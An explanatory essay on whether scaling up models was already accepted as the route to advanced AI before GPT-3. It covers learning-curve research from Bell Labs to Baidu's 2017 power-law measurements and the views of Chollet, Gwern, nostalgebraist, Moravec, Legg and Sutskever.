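# Whether scaling was already the accepted path to advanced AI before GPT-3

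## What was supposedly accepted, and by whom

Scaling, in machine learning, means training a model with more parameters, more data and more computation while leaving its basic design largely unchanged. In May 2020 the company OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, a text-predicting program about ten times the size of any comparable model before it. The design was old, and the change was mostly in size. Researchers disagreed almost at once about whether the result was news. Some said everyone already knew that bigger models were better, while others said hardly anyone had believed it and that OpenAI had succeeded by taking a risk the rest of the field had declined to take.

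Both sides had read the same papers, and much of their disagreement comes from ambiguity about what was supposedly accepted. A researcher in 2019 could be quite sure that a bigger model would translate German better and still think it absurd that size alone would lead to general intelligence.

### Parameters, loss and power laws

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A model's size means its number of parameters. During training, a computer runs examples through the network, compares the output with the right answer, and slightly adjusts each parameter in the direction that would have reduced the error. A language model is trained on text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word.

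Loss measures how badly a model predicts, so lower is better. Language models generally use cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.69 if the model gave the right token a probability of one half, and about 2.3 if it gave it one in ten.

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Because the totals are so large, researchers often use the petaflop/s-day instead, which is 10^15 operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations. In the OpenAI study *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) estimated training compute at roughly six operations per parameter per token of training text. By this estimate, making both the model and the data ten times larger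 takes a hundred times as much compute.

A learning curve plots error against the amount of training data. It often follows a power law, a relation in which multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by another fixed factor:

error = α × m^β

Here m is the number of training examples, α is a constant that depends on the problem, and β is a negative number that determines how steeply the error falls. If β is −0.5, four times the data halves the error, because 4^−0.5 is one half. A system that gets 20% of its answers wrong would then get 10% wrong with four times the data and 5% wrong with sixteen times.

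Theorists had mostly predicted exponents of −0.5 or −1. *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) reported measurements on real tasks at the Chinese search company Baidu, where the exponents were usually between −0.07 and −0.35. Halving the error takes about seven times the data at −0.35 and about 20,000 times at −0.07.

A scaling law is a fitted formula of this kind that predicts loss from model size, data or compute. In Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law for language models, doubling the number of parameters reduces the loss by 5%, so halving the loss through size alone would take a model about 9,000 times larger. Both groups expected the improvement to flatten out eventually, because no model can predict every next word and some error will always remain.

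The dispute centres on OpenAI's GPT models. OpenAI announced the first, GPT, in June 2018. It was a network that learned to predict text from a few thousand books and then received a little extra training for each task. GPT-2 followed in February 2019, with 1.5 billion parameters and more than ten times the data. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) described it as a "direct scale-up" of GPT. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3 in May 2020. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and could often do a new task from a few examples in the prompt, with no further training, which the paper called few-shot learning.

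### Four claims of rising strength

"Scaling works" can mean at least four things.

1. The gains claim: more data and larger models improve results on a given task.
2. The predictability claim: the improvement follows a curve regular enough to forecast.
3. The route claim: scaling up a simple, general design leads to advanced AI.
4. The spending claim: it is therefore worth spending far more on one model than anyone has spent before.

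There is good evidence that the gains claim was accepted well before GPT-3. Hestness and colleagues opened their 2017 paper by saying it was "widely believed" that more data and larger models should improve accuracy, and in June 2018 OpenAI similarly referred to "the well-validated approach of more compute and data". Hestness and colleagues wanted to establish the predictability claim, because a company that can forecast its error rate can work out how much data and hardware a better product will need. They recommended continued investment in computation, but their paper was about tasks such as translation and speech recognition, and its argument doesn't depend on any view about general intelligence.

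Someone can accept all of that and reject what comes after. François Chollet, a Google researcher, published an unusually clear version of this position six months before GPT-3. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he granted that with unlimited training data an experimenter can "buy" any level of skill at a task. But he argued that skill gained this way is not a measure of intelligence, which he defined as how efficiently a system picks up new skills. For example, a program could store every situation it has met in a video game, together with a good move for each, and in a new situation copy the move from the nearest stored one. With enough games it would play superbly. Yet its ability to generalise would stay the same however much data it held, and its builders would have learned nothing about how to make a flexible machine.

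Chollet thought that the deep learning systems of the day were essentially elaborate versions of this lookup table. His main example was OpenAI Five, which had played the equivalent of 45,000 years of the video game Dota 2 and beaten top professionals. Within days of its public release, players well below champion level had found ways to beat it reliably. His view is compatible with the predictability claim, since a lookup table can also improve in an orderly way as it fills up, but it rules out the inference that such improvement leads to general AI.

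The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020), who worked in language processing and had written a good deal about GPT-2, held the first two claims explicitly. In a post on GPT-3 called "a disappointing paper", and in the comments beneath it, nostalgebraist agreed that language-model loss falls smoothly and predictably with size, and that GPT-3 had continued the trend. But the loss is an average over a lot of text. On many individual tasks, the curve for few-shot learning looked nearly flat by 175 billion parameters or was too noisy to read, and nostalgebraist saw no sign of a general reasoner. The blogger also doubted the practical value of few-shot learning, because spending a few days preparing a dataset for one's exact problem would usually give better results with a fraction of the computing power. A later essay, *larger language models may disappoint you*, conceded that the new language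 models were a huge advance, but argued that the smallest of them already had most of it and that scaling up mainly made existing abilities more reliable.

A reader could consistently accept the predictability claim and reject the spending claim, and could even use the first as an argument against the second. An exponent of −0.07 implies that loss will keep falling, but also that further reductions will become ruinously expensive. Which of these a reader notices depends on how much they think the last few points of loss are worth.

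It is also possible to accept the route claim without the spending claim, or the reverse. The roboticist Hans Moravec believed for decades that machine intelligence was largely a matter of computing power, but concluded in 1998 that researchers would have to wait until that power became cheap. Conversely, a company might pay for a very large translation model because better translation makes money, without having any theory of intelligence.

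### The strong and weak scaling hypotheses

The fullest statement of the route claim from 2020 is *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay by the independent writer Gwern that also introduced the terms people now use to debate the claim. Gwern (2020) defined the strong scaling hypothesis as the claim that once researchers have found a design that scales, they can simply train ever larger versions of it on enough varied data, and ever more sophisticated behaviour will emerge, up to general intelligence. Gwern reasoned that a network trained to predict everything in a large and varied body of text will first learn simple patterns, starting with letter frequencies, then spelling, then which words go together. After that, the only errors left are those that require some understanding of the world to fix, such as whether ice cream in a freezer melts.

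The weak scaling hypothesis holds that advanced AI needs great scale and also several algorithms that nobody has yet invented. Gwern attributed this view to DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, and described its programme as rebuilding a mammalian brain module by module, with each module large and expensive. Gwern was an outsider to DeepMind and was arguing for the rival view.

The two hypotheses are closer than their names suggest. Even the strong version requires one invention, a design that scales, and its supporters in 2020 held that the transformer (the type of network behind all three GPT models) was already such a design. Supporters of the weak version think more inventions are needed. Both groups want a lot of computing power, so evidence that a laboratory valued it, or even bought a lot of it, does not show which hypothesis its researchers held. Gwern also wrote the definitions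 after GPT-3 had appeared, so using them to sort the researchers of 2017 or 2019 means applying a question that few of those researchers had been asked.

### Three senses of "accepted"

"Accepted" is no clearer than "scaling". It might mean that most AI researchers believed a claim, that the leading laboratories had built their strategy on it, or that somebody was spending large sums to act on it.

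Surveys are the natural evidence for majority opinion if they have the right question, a reasonable sample and a known date. Without such surveys, we can look to remarks like the one in the Baidu paper about what is "widely believed". These are useful but weaker evidence, because Hestness and colleagues had not polled anyone, and authors have a reason to present their starting point as generally accepted.

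A laboratory's strategy shows in its published plans, its hiring and, above all, what it gives up. OpenAI, for instance, changed from a pure nonprofit into a nonprofit that controls a for-profit company. Gwern thinks it did so because it needed a lot of money for computers and had no rich parent company to provide it.

Budgets, model sizes and compute totals are the firmest evidence of who accepted scaling, but they are easy to misread. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, nearly 4,000 times the 0.96 that OpenAI reported for the first GPT, but only about twice the 1,860 that OpenAI estimated for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program of 2017. AlphaGo Zero shows that DeepMind was willing to scale up a method once it worked on a problem the company cared about. That falls well short of showing that DeepMind accepted scaling as the path to advanced AI.

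Scaling could be accepted in one of these three senses and not the others. Gwern estimated that GPT-3 cost perhaps $5 million to train, which is a lot for a machine-learning experiment but very little for a large company. So a few people with a budget could act on the spending claim even if most of their colleagues thought them foolish.

For all three, a document from before May 2020 is better evidence than a memory from after it, because people who know how something turned out tend to remember having expected it. One reader asked nostalgebraist what the blogger's experience would have predicted about a model with 175 billion parameters before anyone had built it. Nostalgebraist replied that simple extrapolation from earlier models would have predicted better performance. That may well be true, but nostalgebraist had already seen the results. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Gwern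 complained that within half a year of GPT-3 researchers were scrambling to explain that they had predicted it all along. This is also a recollection, and Gwern was a partisan with an interest in the critics having been wrong. Admissions that cut against a writer's own side deserve more trust. In the original essay, Gwern admits having suspected, before GPT-3, that the curves were starting to bend.

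### In the air, or a minority bet

On one reading, the idea of scaling was already widespread and GPT-3 was the next step. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) traces the study of power laws in model size back to at least the 1980s. Several organisations were also building larger language models at the same time. In the GPT-3 paper, Brown and colleagues list the progression from 100 million parameters in 2018 through 300 million, 1.5 billion, 8 billion and 11 billion to 17 billion in early 2020. According to nostalgebraist, GPT-2 had been the real advance, because it showed the power of much bigger models when people did not yet know about it, and "now everyone knows". On this account, the common knowledge would have been only fifteen months old when GPT-3 came out, and OpenAI would have been its source.

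On the other reading, few people believed in scaling. Gwern counted only a handful of diehards in the previous decade, among them Moravec, DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, and Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei of OpenAI. Google's laboratories had the hardware, budgets and people to build GPT-3 first, but Gwern thought they lacked conviction. As evidence, Gwern pointed out that five months after the GPT-3 paper, no one had announced a comparable model (one that uses all its parameters on every input) with more than the 17 billion parameters already reached in early 2020, let alone one that matched GPT-3. This is suggestive, although five months is a short time to plan, fund and finish such a project.

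The same list of model sizes can support both sides. Many groups were steadily building larger models, but none of the earlier steps was much more than fivefold, while OpenAI's last one was tenfold. The two sides are also largely discussing different claims. When nostalgebraist says that everyone knew, he means that they knew bigger transformers do better. When Gwern says that almost no one believed, he means that few believed this would lead to general intelligence and justify the expense. They could both be right about that, but they do disagree about what the other laboratories would have done if OpenAI had stayed small.

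That conflict is why the history matters even to people with no interest in machine learning itself. Counterfactual credit measures how much later, or how differently, something would have happened without a contribution. If scaling was already widely accepted, another company would have trained its own GPT-3 before long, and OpenAI's counterfactual credit is modest. If it was a minority bet, publishing the result may have mattered as much as obtaining it. Gwern quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener as saying that the most important thing anyone could reveal about the atomic bomb was that it existed, since a scientist who knows that a problem has an answer is already halfway to finding it. People who think the race to build larger models is dangerous will call the same quantity blame, so a defender of OpenAI cannot credit the company with seeing what nobody else saw and also excuse it because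 everyone was about to do the same.

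## Measured gains from more data and larger models, 1980s to 2017

Measurements of the gains from more data and larger models are much older than the GPT models. In 1993 researchers at Bell Labs extrapolated a neural network's error from small training sets to decide whether a bigger network was worth the computing time. By 2007 Google had trained a language model on several times as much text as OpenAI would later use for GPT-3. Researchers took much longer to check whether the curves had the same shape across different kinds of task, so in 2017 the gains were established but their predictability was still an open question.

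### Theory, and a forecast at Bell Labs

*The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) dates the mathematical study of learning curves for machines back to at least 1965. In the late 1980s, computer scientists proved power-law bounds on how many examples a program needs to reach a given error rate. The proofs rested on strong assumptions, for instance that at least one candidate model could fit the data perfectly. Hestness and colleagues reviewed this work in 2017 and found the bounds mostly too loose for real applications. Other theorists used methods from statistical physics to calculate the error to expect on average.

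In the simplest case, someone who estimates a fair coin's chance of heads by counting will be off by about 4 percentage points on average after 100 flips and about 2 points after 400. Four times the data halves the error, so the exponent is −0.5.

In *Four Types of Learning Curves*, Amari, Fujita and Shinomoto (1992) worked out how error falls with the number of training examples, t, in different kinds of problems. When the training labels contain no mistakes, the error falls in proportion to 1/t if exactly one setting of the machine's parameters is correct, and 1/t² if a whole region of settings is correct. With noisy labels, the decline slows to 1/√t for a machine that always gives the same answer to the same input. For a machine that answers partly at random, the error follows c + a/t and never drops below c.

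In *Learning Curves* (1993), Cortes, Jackel and colleagues put such curves to practical use at AT&T Bell Laboratories. They had 60,000 images of handwritten digits and many possible networks, but only enough computing time to train a few of them on the full set. Training every candidate on a small sample and keeping the best could select the wrong network, because learning curves can cross. In their illustration, the network that does best with 10,000 examples is the wrong choice if the full database has more than 15,000.

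They therefore measured each candidate at several small sizes and fitted a curve through the points. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, write the formula as

error = a × x^b + c

Here x is the number of training examples, b is a negative number, and c is the error that would remain with unlimited data. Caballero and colleagues know of no one who had modelled the error of a multilayer network this way before.

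The three constants a, b and c are hard to estimate from a single curve, so Cortes and colleagues also measured the network's error on its training examples. This error starts low and rises towards c as the examples become too numerous to memorise, while the error on new examples falls towards c. If the two approach c symmetrically, their sum is always 2c and their difference is 2a × x^b, where x is the number of training examples. On a plot with two logarithmic axes, the sum is a flat line and the difference is a sloping straight line. A researcher can draw both lines from a few short training runs and extend them to the full database.

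The most realistic test compared LeNet, an existing digit-reading network, with a modified version. With 12,000 examples it was already clear that the modified network would do better, but training it on the full database would take three weeks, and Cortes and colleagues wanted to know how much they would gain. From three data points, they forecast that its error would be less than half LeNet's. They then ran the full training, and the measured error agreed well with the forecast.

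The new network was LeNet with more feature maps, which are pattern detectors. The Bell Labs group enlarged a known design, gave it more data and used an extrapolated curve to justify a budget of three weeks. This was scaling in the modern sense, 27 years before GPT-3, though the goal was only to read digits.

Their exponents fell between −0.5 and −1, as the physicists had calculated. They also noticed that harder tasks had exponents closer to zero, meaning that more data helped least on the tasks with the highest error. No existing theory explained this pattern.

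### A billion words

By 2001, language-processing studies of parsing, the task of working out a sentence's grammatical structure, had used up to about a million words of training text, and performance seemed to be levelling off as the amount of text increased. Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft Research found a similar pattern on a different task.

Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, wanted a better grammar checker. Before trying more sophisticated algorithms, they tested what would happen if they gave an existing one far more text. The task was to choose between words that people confuse, such as "principal" and "principle" or "then" and "than". Training data was easy to get because well-edited text already contains the right word. The researcher hides that word and the program guesses it, so nobody has to label anything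 by hand. Language models learn from text in the same way, but they predict every word.

Banko and Brill collected a billion words of news, scientific abstracts, government transcripts and literature, about a thousand times more than anyone had used for this problem. They trained four standard learning algorithms on growing portions of it and tested them on a million words from the *Wall Street Journal*. Accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount with every tenfold increase in data, and it was still rising at a billion words.

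The earlier curve seemed to flatten partly because it was plotted on an ordinary axis, running from 100,000 words to a million. If each tenfold increase in data brings the same gain, an ordinary axis crowds the gains into the left-hand edge and the rest of the line looks almost flat. On a logarithmic axis the same relation is a straight line, so the choice of axis could affect how optimistic a researcher was about scale. Viering and Loog warn more generally that an ordinary axis can hide small but real gains from more data.

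Their companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, reports that the worst algorithm, trained on about 20 million words, beat the best algorithm trained on one million. One trivial program chose whichever of the confusable words had appeared most often between the same two neighbours, or used one neighbour alone if that pair was not in its training data. Trained on 10 million words, this program beat all the more sophisticated ones trained on one million.

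This experiment is the standard evidence that more data matters more than better algorithms, but it also supports the conclusion that the choice of algorithm still mattered at scale. The trivial program was among the best at a million words and the worst at a billion, so small experiments had been leading researchers to pick the wrong algorithm. Cortes and colleagues had illustrated this danger with their crossing curves.

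Banko and Brill also examined a sample of the mistakes that one algorithm still made after training on a billion words, and found that more data alone would not fix all of them. In 57% of the mistakes, a useful clue was present but had never occurred in training, so more text might help. In another 42%, the nearby words the program looked at were not enough to determine the right answer, as in "It's like you're king of the hill". More text would not help with these unless the program also took in more of the context.

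Most language tasks also lack free labels. The two researchers estimated that marking the part of speech of a billion words by hand would cost $15 million. So they trained ten classifiers on a million labelled words, used them to label the rest, and kept only the examples on which all ten agreed. For choosing between "then" and "than", accuracy rose from 96.2% to 97.2% as the text grew to 100 million words, then fell to 95.9% at 500 million. With correct labels, accuracy showed no sign of levelling off and reached 98.8% at the full billion words.

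A reply, *A very very large corpus doesn't always yield reliable estimates*, tested whether a billion words were enough to reliably estimate even the simplest statistic, how often each word occurs. The estimates converged for many words but did not converge for some.

In 2001, Banko and Brill still had to argue that the field should move effort from comparing algorithms on small collections of text to building larger ones. By their count, the average training set at the Workshop on Very Large Corpora had hardly changed in size between 1995 and 2000, while the web had grown to perhaps 500 billion words. Researchers may have agreed in principle that more data helps, but most were not acting on it.

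### Google's translation models

At a workshop in 2005, Franz Och of Google showed a chart, which still survives, of translation quality against the number of words in the training text. Quality rose with each increase in training text, up to a system trained on more than a trillion words with over a thousand processor cores. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) describes listeners who were visibly shaken and students who wondered what was left of their dissertations. One of the paper's authors was in the room, but the account was written 18 years later by people looking for a parallel with ChatGPT.

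Och's system had two main parts. One estimated which English phrases could correspond to a given Arabic phrase, and it had to learn from texts that people had already translated. The other, a language model, estimated whether the output was likely English. It could learn from any English text, so Google could make it almost as large as it wanted.

*Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants, Popat and colleagues, 2007) reported training an n-gram model on up to 2 trillion tokens. An n-gram model counts how often short sequences of words occur and uses the counts to estimate what comes next. This one held up to 300 billion such sequences. The main difficulty with n-gram models is handling sequences that never occurred in training. Careful methods for this, such as Kneser-Ney smoothing, require a lot of computation at that size. Brants and colleagues instead used a crude rule that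 replaces a missing sequence's count with the count for a shorter one, reduced by a fixed factor. They named it Stupid Backoff and found that its quality approached that of Kneser-Ney as the training data grew.

GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion tokens, as estimated from its size and training compute using the rule of six operations per parameter per token. Brants and colleagues had used nearly seven times as much text 13 years earlier, and their model stored more word sequences than GPT-3 has parameters. A stored count does much less than a parameter in a neural network, so the two models are only loosely comparable. Still, the huge model and amount of text gave Google a better translator, and nobody took it for a step towards a general reasoner. Believers in the strong scaling hypothesis can fairly reply that counting word sequences is not a design that scales in the required sense,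 but they then concede that the design has to be right first.

Och's chart had already shown that each equal step in quality required doubling the data. The first few doublings were easy because researchers had let their methods fall so far behind the available hardware. After that, each step meant doubling the cost of the hardware or waiting for it to improve. According to Saphra and colleagues, well-funded groups then looked for faster gains elsewhere. Others wrote more efficient software, and in 2013 an academic group with modest machines clearly won the main public contest in translation into English. Soon afterwards, neural networks replaced the whole approach. Google's older system was still a lookup table of phrases when it was retired.

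Someone who had lived through this decade could reasonably draw two conclusions. The first was that adding more text had worked better than almost every attempt to add knowledge of grammar or meaning. The second was that further gains had then required far more text, and the next big advance had come from a different kind of model. A person who held the second view would have accepted the gains claim but expected the gains from scale to diminish again.

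In a 2009 essay called "The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data", the Google researchers Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira argued that simple models with a great deal of data do better than elaborate models with less. They thought speech recognition and translation had advanced faster than other language tasks because people already transcribe speech and translate documents every day, which produces training data as a by-product. They advised choosing methods that could learn from unlabelled text, which is far more plentiful than labelled text. GPT later followed that advice closely, but the essay was about making language software work, and its examples came from the counting models of the time.

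### Neural networks catch up

The results from Microsoft and Google provide little evidence about neural networks, which were out of fashion in the 2000s. Andrew Ng, then a Stanford professor, was an early advocate of scaling them up. In his letter *Focus on the Future, Learn From the Past*, written at the end of 2024, he recalls a chart made by his students Adam Coates and Honglak Lee, which he presented at a research meeting in 2010. It plotted image-recognition accuracy against the number of features, or pattern detectors, in the model. Across a range of models, the larger ones did better. Ng says that if he had to name one reason he pushed to start Google Brain, Google's deep learning team, and made scaling its first goal, it would be this chart.

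Coates and Lee varied the size of the model, whereas Banko and Brill and the translation researchers had mainly varied the amount of data. Model size later made the GPT series famous.

Ng also remembers that scaling up neural networks was controversial, that he was "on the fringe", and that around 2008 Yoshua Bengio, another leading neural network researcher, advised him to work on inventing algorithms instead. Ng's account favors him and came about 16 years after the conversation, but it would be surprising if he had invented the general skepticism. If his memory is roughly accurate, even the claim that scaling neural networks brings gains was disputed in about 2010, at least as a guide to what researchers should work on. The claim was widely accepted by 2017, so opinion changed in less than a decade.

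Much of the evidence for gains from more data came from products. In 2016, Dario Amodei, later of OpenAI, and his colleagues at Baidu published Deep Speech 2, a speech recogniser. They trained a 68-million-parameter model on different amounts of recorded speech and found that the rate of wrongly transcribed words fell as a power law in the amount of speech. Hestness and colleagues later retrained a version of the system on portions of the same 11,940 hours of recordings and found that ten times the hours roughly halved the share of wrong characters.

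In 2017 Chen Sun and colleagues at Google ran a similar experiment with 300 million images. Their paper, *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, was named after the 2009 essay. Accuracy kept improving as the collection grew, but they concluded that it improved logarithmically, whereas the Baidu speech group had found a power law. Hestness and colleagues called Sun's conclusion curious.

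Logarithmic curves and power laws are easy to confuse. Each tenfold increase in data removes the same *amount* of error on a logarithmic curve, but the same *fraction* of the remaining error on a power law. With a small exponent, the two are nearly the same at first. If the exponent is −0.07, ten times the data multiplies the error by 0.85 on the power law and by 0.84 on a logarithmic curve with the same initial slope. With 100 times the data, the figures are 0.72 and 0.68, and ordinary measurement noise could hide the difference. With 10,000 times the data, they are 0.52 and 0.36, and at about 1.6 million times the data the logarithmic curve reaches zero error, which is absurd for most tasks.

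As late as 2017, two well-equipped laboratories agreed that more data helped but described the improvement with different formulas. Which formula is right hardly matters to a company deciding whether to double its data, but it matters a great deal to anyone forecasting the performance of a model thousands of times larger.

### The Baidu measurements

Hestness and colleagues at Baidu tried to determine the shape of the curve relating error to the amount of training data. They measured it in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, whereas earlier experiments had each covered one application. The work took about 50 years of processing time on GPUs, the graphics chips on which researchers train neural networks.

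For each application, the researchers took networks that had recently set records, shuffled the training data, and cut it into portions that roughly doubled in size, from around a thousandth of the data up to most or all of it in some cases. They tested every model on the same examples. At each data size they searched for the model that fitted best, so the network grew with the data. They also removed techniques meant to limit memorising, since these would have obscured the effect of size.

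Models of a fixed size gained less from additional data as they ran out of capacity. In German-to-English translation, the errors of networks with 17 million and 48 million parameters followed the Bell Labs formula, a power law plus a constant, with exponents of −0.36 and −0.30. Each network improved quickly and then began to level off. Taking the best result from any model size at each data size removed the levelling off over most of the range, but the slope was much shallower, at −0.128. In speech recognition, a model with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at about 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at about 860 hours.

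The exponents varied enormously between tasks. To find how much data it takes to halve an error, call the required multiple k. Then k^β must equal one half, so

k = 2^(−1/β)

An exponent of −0.35 gives a multiple of 2^2.86, or about 7, and an exponent of −0.07 gives 2^14.3, or about 20,000. The last column below shows the results of the same formula for the measurements from Hestness and colleagues.

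| Task | What they measured | Exponent | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Right answer missing from the top five guesses | −0.488 | 4 times |
| Images | Cross-entropy loss | −0.350 | 7 times |
| Images | First guess wrong | −0.309 | 9 times |
| Speech | Characters wrong | about −0.30 | 10 times |
| Translation | Tokens wrong | −0.128 | 225 times |
| Next character of text | Cross-entropy loss | −0.094 | 1,600 times |
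| Next word of text | Cross-entropy loss | −0.066 to −0.070 | 20,000 to 36,000 times |

The exponent in the top row lies outside the range of −0.07 to −0.35 that the authors gave as typical, although it comes from the same networks and images as the two rows below it. The exponent therefore depends partly on how error is measured. Counting an answer as correct if it is anywhere in the network's top five guesses sometimes produces a steeper curve.

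The bottom row, for language models, could easily have put someone off scaling. Hestness and colleagues trained their word models on up to 40% of a collection of about a billion words. Halving the loss would take twenty thousand times as much data, or some 8 trillion words, four times what Brants and colleagues had used. It would also take about 930 times more parameters, because the best size for a word model in the Hestness experiments rose roughly as the 0.69 power of the data. If training compute grows as data times parameters, that is nearly 19 million times as much computation. For images, the same calculation gives a little over 20 times as much.

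Halving a language model's loss is a much larger improvement than it sounds, because the loss is a logarithm. A model with a loss of 4 is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing among 55 equally likely words. With an exponent of −0.07, ten times the data lowers the loss by only 15%, to 3.4, which is equivalent to choosing among 30 words. That 15% reduction in loss therefore cuts the number of options by nearly half.

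The second main finding was that better designs lowered the curve without making it steeper. The group compared two different recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time and carry a memory forward. Their curves for word prediction had almost the same slope, as did the curves for two very different speech recognisers. In character prediction, a different training procedure lowered the loss by about 5% but did not change the exponent.

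The measurements suggest that new designs matter in the long run, along with data and computing power. If a better design cuts the loss by 10% at every dataset size, it is equivalent to multiplying the data by a factor that depends on the slope of the curve. That factor is about 1.35 at an exponent of −0.35 and about 4.5 at −0.07. A one-off improvement in design therefore saves much more data where the curve is shallow, because adding data there does little to reduce the loss. The study also covered a narrow range of designs. All the language models were recurrent networks, so the results could not show how a transformer's curve would slope.

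The straightness of the lines also calls for some caution. At the largest sizes, the measured errors tended to drift above the trend. Hestness and colleagues attributed this to the difficulty of training big networks, and they usually recovered a good part of the gap by adjusting the training settings. They advised others that a departure from the power law probably means something is wrong with the training. This may be good engineering advice, and the successful adjustments support it, but an experimenter who works hardest on the points that miss the line will get a straighter line than one who treats every point alike.

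Later reviewers have been more skeptical that power laws hold universally. Viering and Loog surveyed several decades of learning curves, concluded that no single formula fits them all, and collected cases in which more data makes a program worse. Caballero and colleagues compared several formulas by fitting each to results at smaller scales and checking its forecasts for larger ones. For the image tasks, scale meant the amount of training data. The power law plus a constant gave the best forecast on about 4% of the image tasks and 5% of the language tasks. Their own formula, which has more adjustable constants and allows the slope to change, gave the best forecast on most. Many of these were tasks the model had not directly trained on, and performance on such tasks is harder to forecast than the losses in the Baidu study. The Baidu result has held up better for describing how a network improves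 at the task it is training for than for predicting everything the network can do.

### What was "widely believed" in 2017

The Baidu group's remark that people "widely believed" in more data and larger models is some of the best dated evidence in this dispute, since it was made more than two years before GPT-3. The industry's behaviour supports it. Companies paid for nearly 12,000 hours of transcribed speech and gathered 300 million images, which they would not have done unless they expected better products. Results from Bell Labs onwards also gave people good grounds for the belief. By 2017, it was common knowledge among people who built machine learning systems that more data and larger models improved results.

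Whether these gains were predictable, however, was still unsettled in 2017. Hestness and colleagues offered evidence that they were, but wrote in their review of earlier experiments that the community had "yet to definitively conclude" that power laws should hold across most of deep learning. The Google image study, published the same year, supports that assessment, since it found a logarithmic curve rather than a power law. Jones credits Hestness and colleagues with bringing the power laws to the attention of a contemporary audience, which suggests that the older work from Bell Labs had not done so. Kaplan and colleagues' laws for transformers, which became famous, came more than two years after the Hestness paper.

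Nothing in the study bears directly on the claim that scaling is the route to advanced AI. The researchers trained each network to do one task and measured how well it did that task. They attributed progress in deep learning to better designs, more data and more computation, and presented the last two as a lower-risk complement to the search for better designs. Their curves end at a floor of irreducible error, beyond which a particular application, such as translation, might count as solved. They were also interested in techniques that would beat the power law by making the curve steeper, and they suggested trying several kinds, including better data filtering and learning from few examples.

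The results in "Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically" (2017) did not point towards the GPT models either. Of the four applications tested, language modelling had the most regular curves but also the shallowest, meaning that error fell most slowly as data grew. The paper warned that language models would need significantly more data to improve significantly. On this evidence, a manager in 2017 who had a large computing budget and wanted quick returns would have spent it on images or speech.

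## Who bet on scale and who objected, up to early 2020

The few people who thought scale might lead to general intelligence had mostly started from a comparison between computers and brains rather than from learning curves like Baidu's.

### Forecasts from hardware

Hans Moravec made the comparison with the retina, because biologists understood it well and robot builders had written programs that did a similar job. As Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, described it, a human retina processes about ten images a second, each of about a million points, and detects edges and movement at each point. A robot vision program needed about 100 computer instructions for one such detection. Matching the retina therefore takes

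10 images × 1,000,000 points × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions a second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated that matching the whole brain would take 100 trillion instructions a second. He then extrapolated the long decline in the price of computing and concluded that a machine this powerful would cost about $1,000 in the 2020s.

The estimate is rough. Anders Sandberg, one of the paper's reviewers, worked from the number of connections in the cortex and got a figure 100 times higher. But Moravec thought computers were by then doubling in performance every year, and at that pace a hundredfold error moves the date by less than seven years. A forecast of this type therefore depends much less on accurate figures for the brain than on the assumption that AI will arrive when the hardware does.

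The economist Robin Hanson challenged that assumption in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). Moravec's evidence came from chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting, where programs had improved as machines got faster. Hanson pointed out that many AI researchers had long avoided those fields because they thought processing power was the bottleneck there. They worked instead on problems where they thought the bottleneck was how much a program knew. Moravec answered that most human intuition is unconscious and needs enormous amounts of both computation and accumulated knowledge. When Hanson pressed him, Moravec called computing power "the pacing factor for AI" under current circumstances, but granted that other bottlenecks would appear if someone gave a few researchers a giant machine overnight.

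Hanson also asked why, if computing power sets the pace, the field shouldn't dismiss most of its researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. Moravec answered with a small model in which human-level AI needs a million times the power of an ordinary workstation and the cost of computing halves every year. A thousand researchers with one workstation each would succeed in year 20. If the field kept only ten researchers and gave each a $10 million machine, they would have enough computing power in year 14. But Moravec thought the ten would fail, because AI would take a great deal of trial and error and ten people couldn't try enough things. He did speculate that "Microsoft or someone else" might greatly increase its researchers' computing power, and expected this to speed up the work somewhat.

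So in 1998 Moravec accepted a version of the route claim, and considered but rejected the spending claim. He didn't hold the strong scaling hypothesis either, although *The Scaling Hypothesis* counts him among its prophets. In the same exchange he wrote that designs more specialised than neural networks seemed much superior for controlling robots. He thought hardware would determine when advanced AI arrived, but engineers would still have to find out what to run on it.

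Shane Legg's forecasts had a similar structure. In a blog post at the end of 2009, shortly before he co-founded DeepMind, Legg wrote that for the past ten years he had predicted roughly human-level AI around 2025, and that his average estimate was now 2028. Half of his argument rested on the growth of computing power and the other half on neuroscience. He thought researchers already had a good idea of how the brain learns from reward, and expected the cortex to be the hard part. This is the weak form of the route claim, in which researchers still have to find at least one major algorithm.

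### Sutskever's guarantee and Amodei's blob

In December 2014, while presenting a neural translation system at the main machine learning conference, Ilya Sutskever argued that a big enough ten-layer network, trained on enough examples, should be able to do anything people do in a fraction of a second. He reasoned that neurons are so slow that the brain can take only about ten sequential steps in a tenth of a second, and a ten-layer network also performs ten steps. With a large dataset and a very big network, he told the audience, "success is guaranteed".

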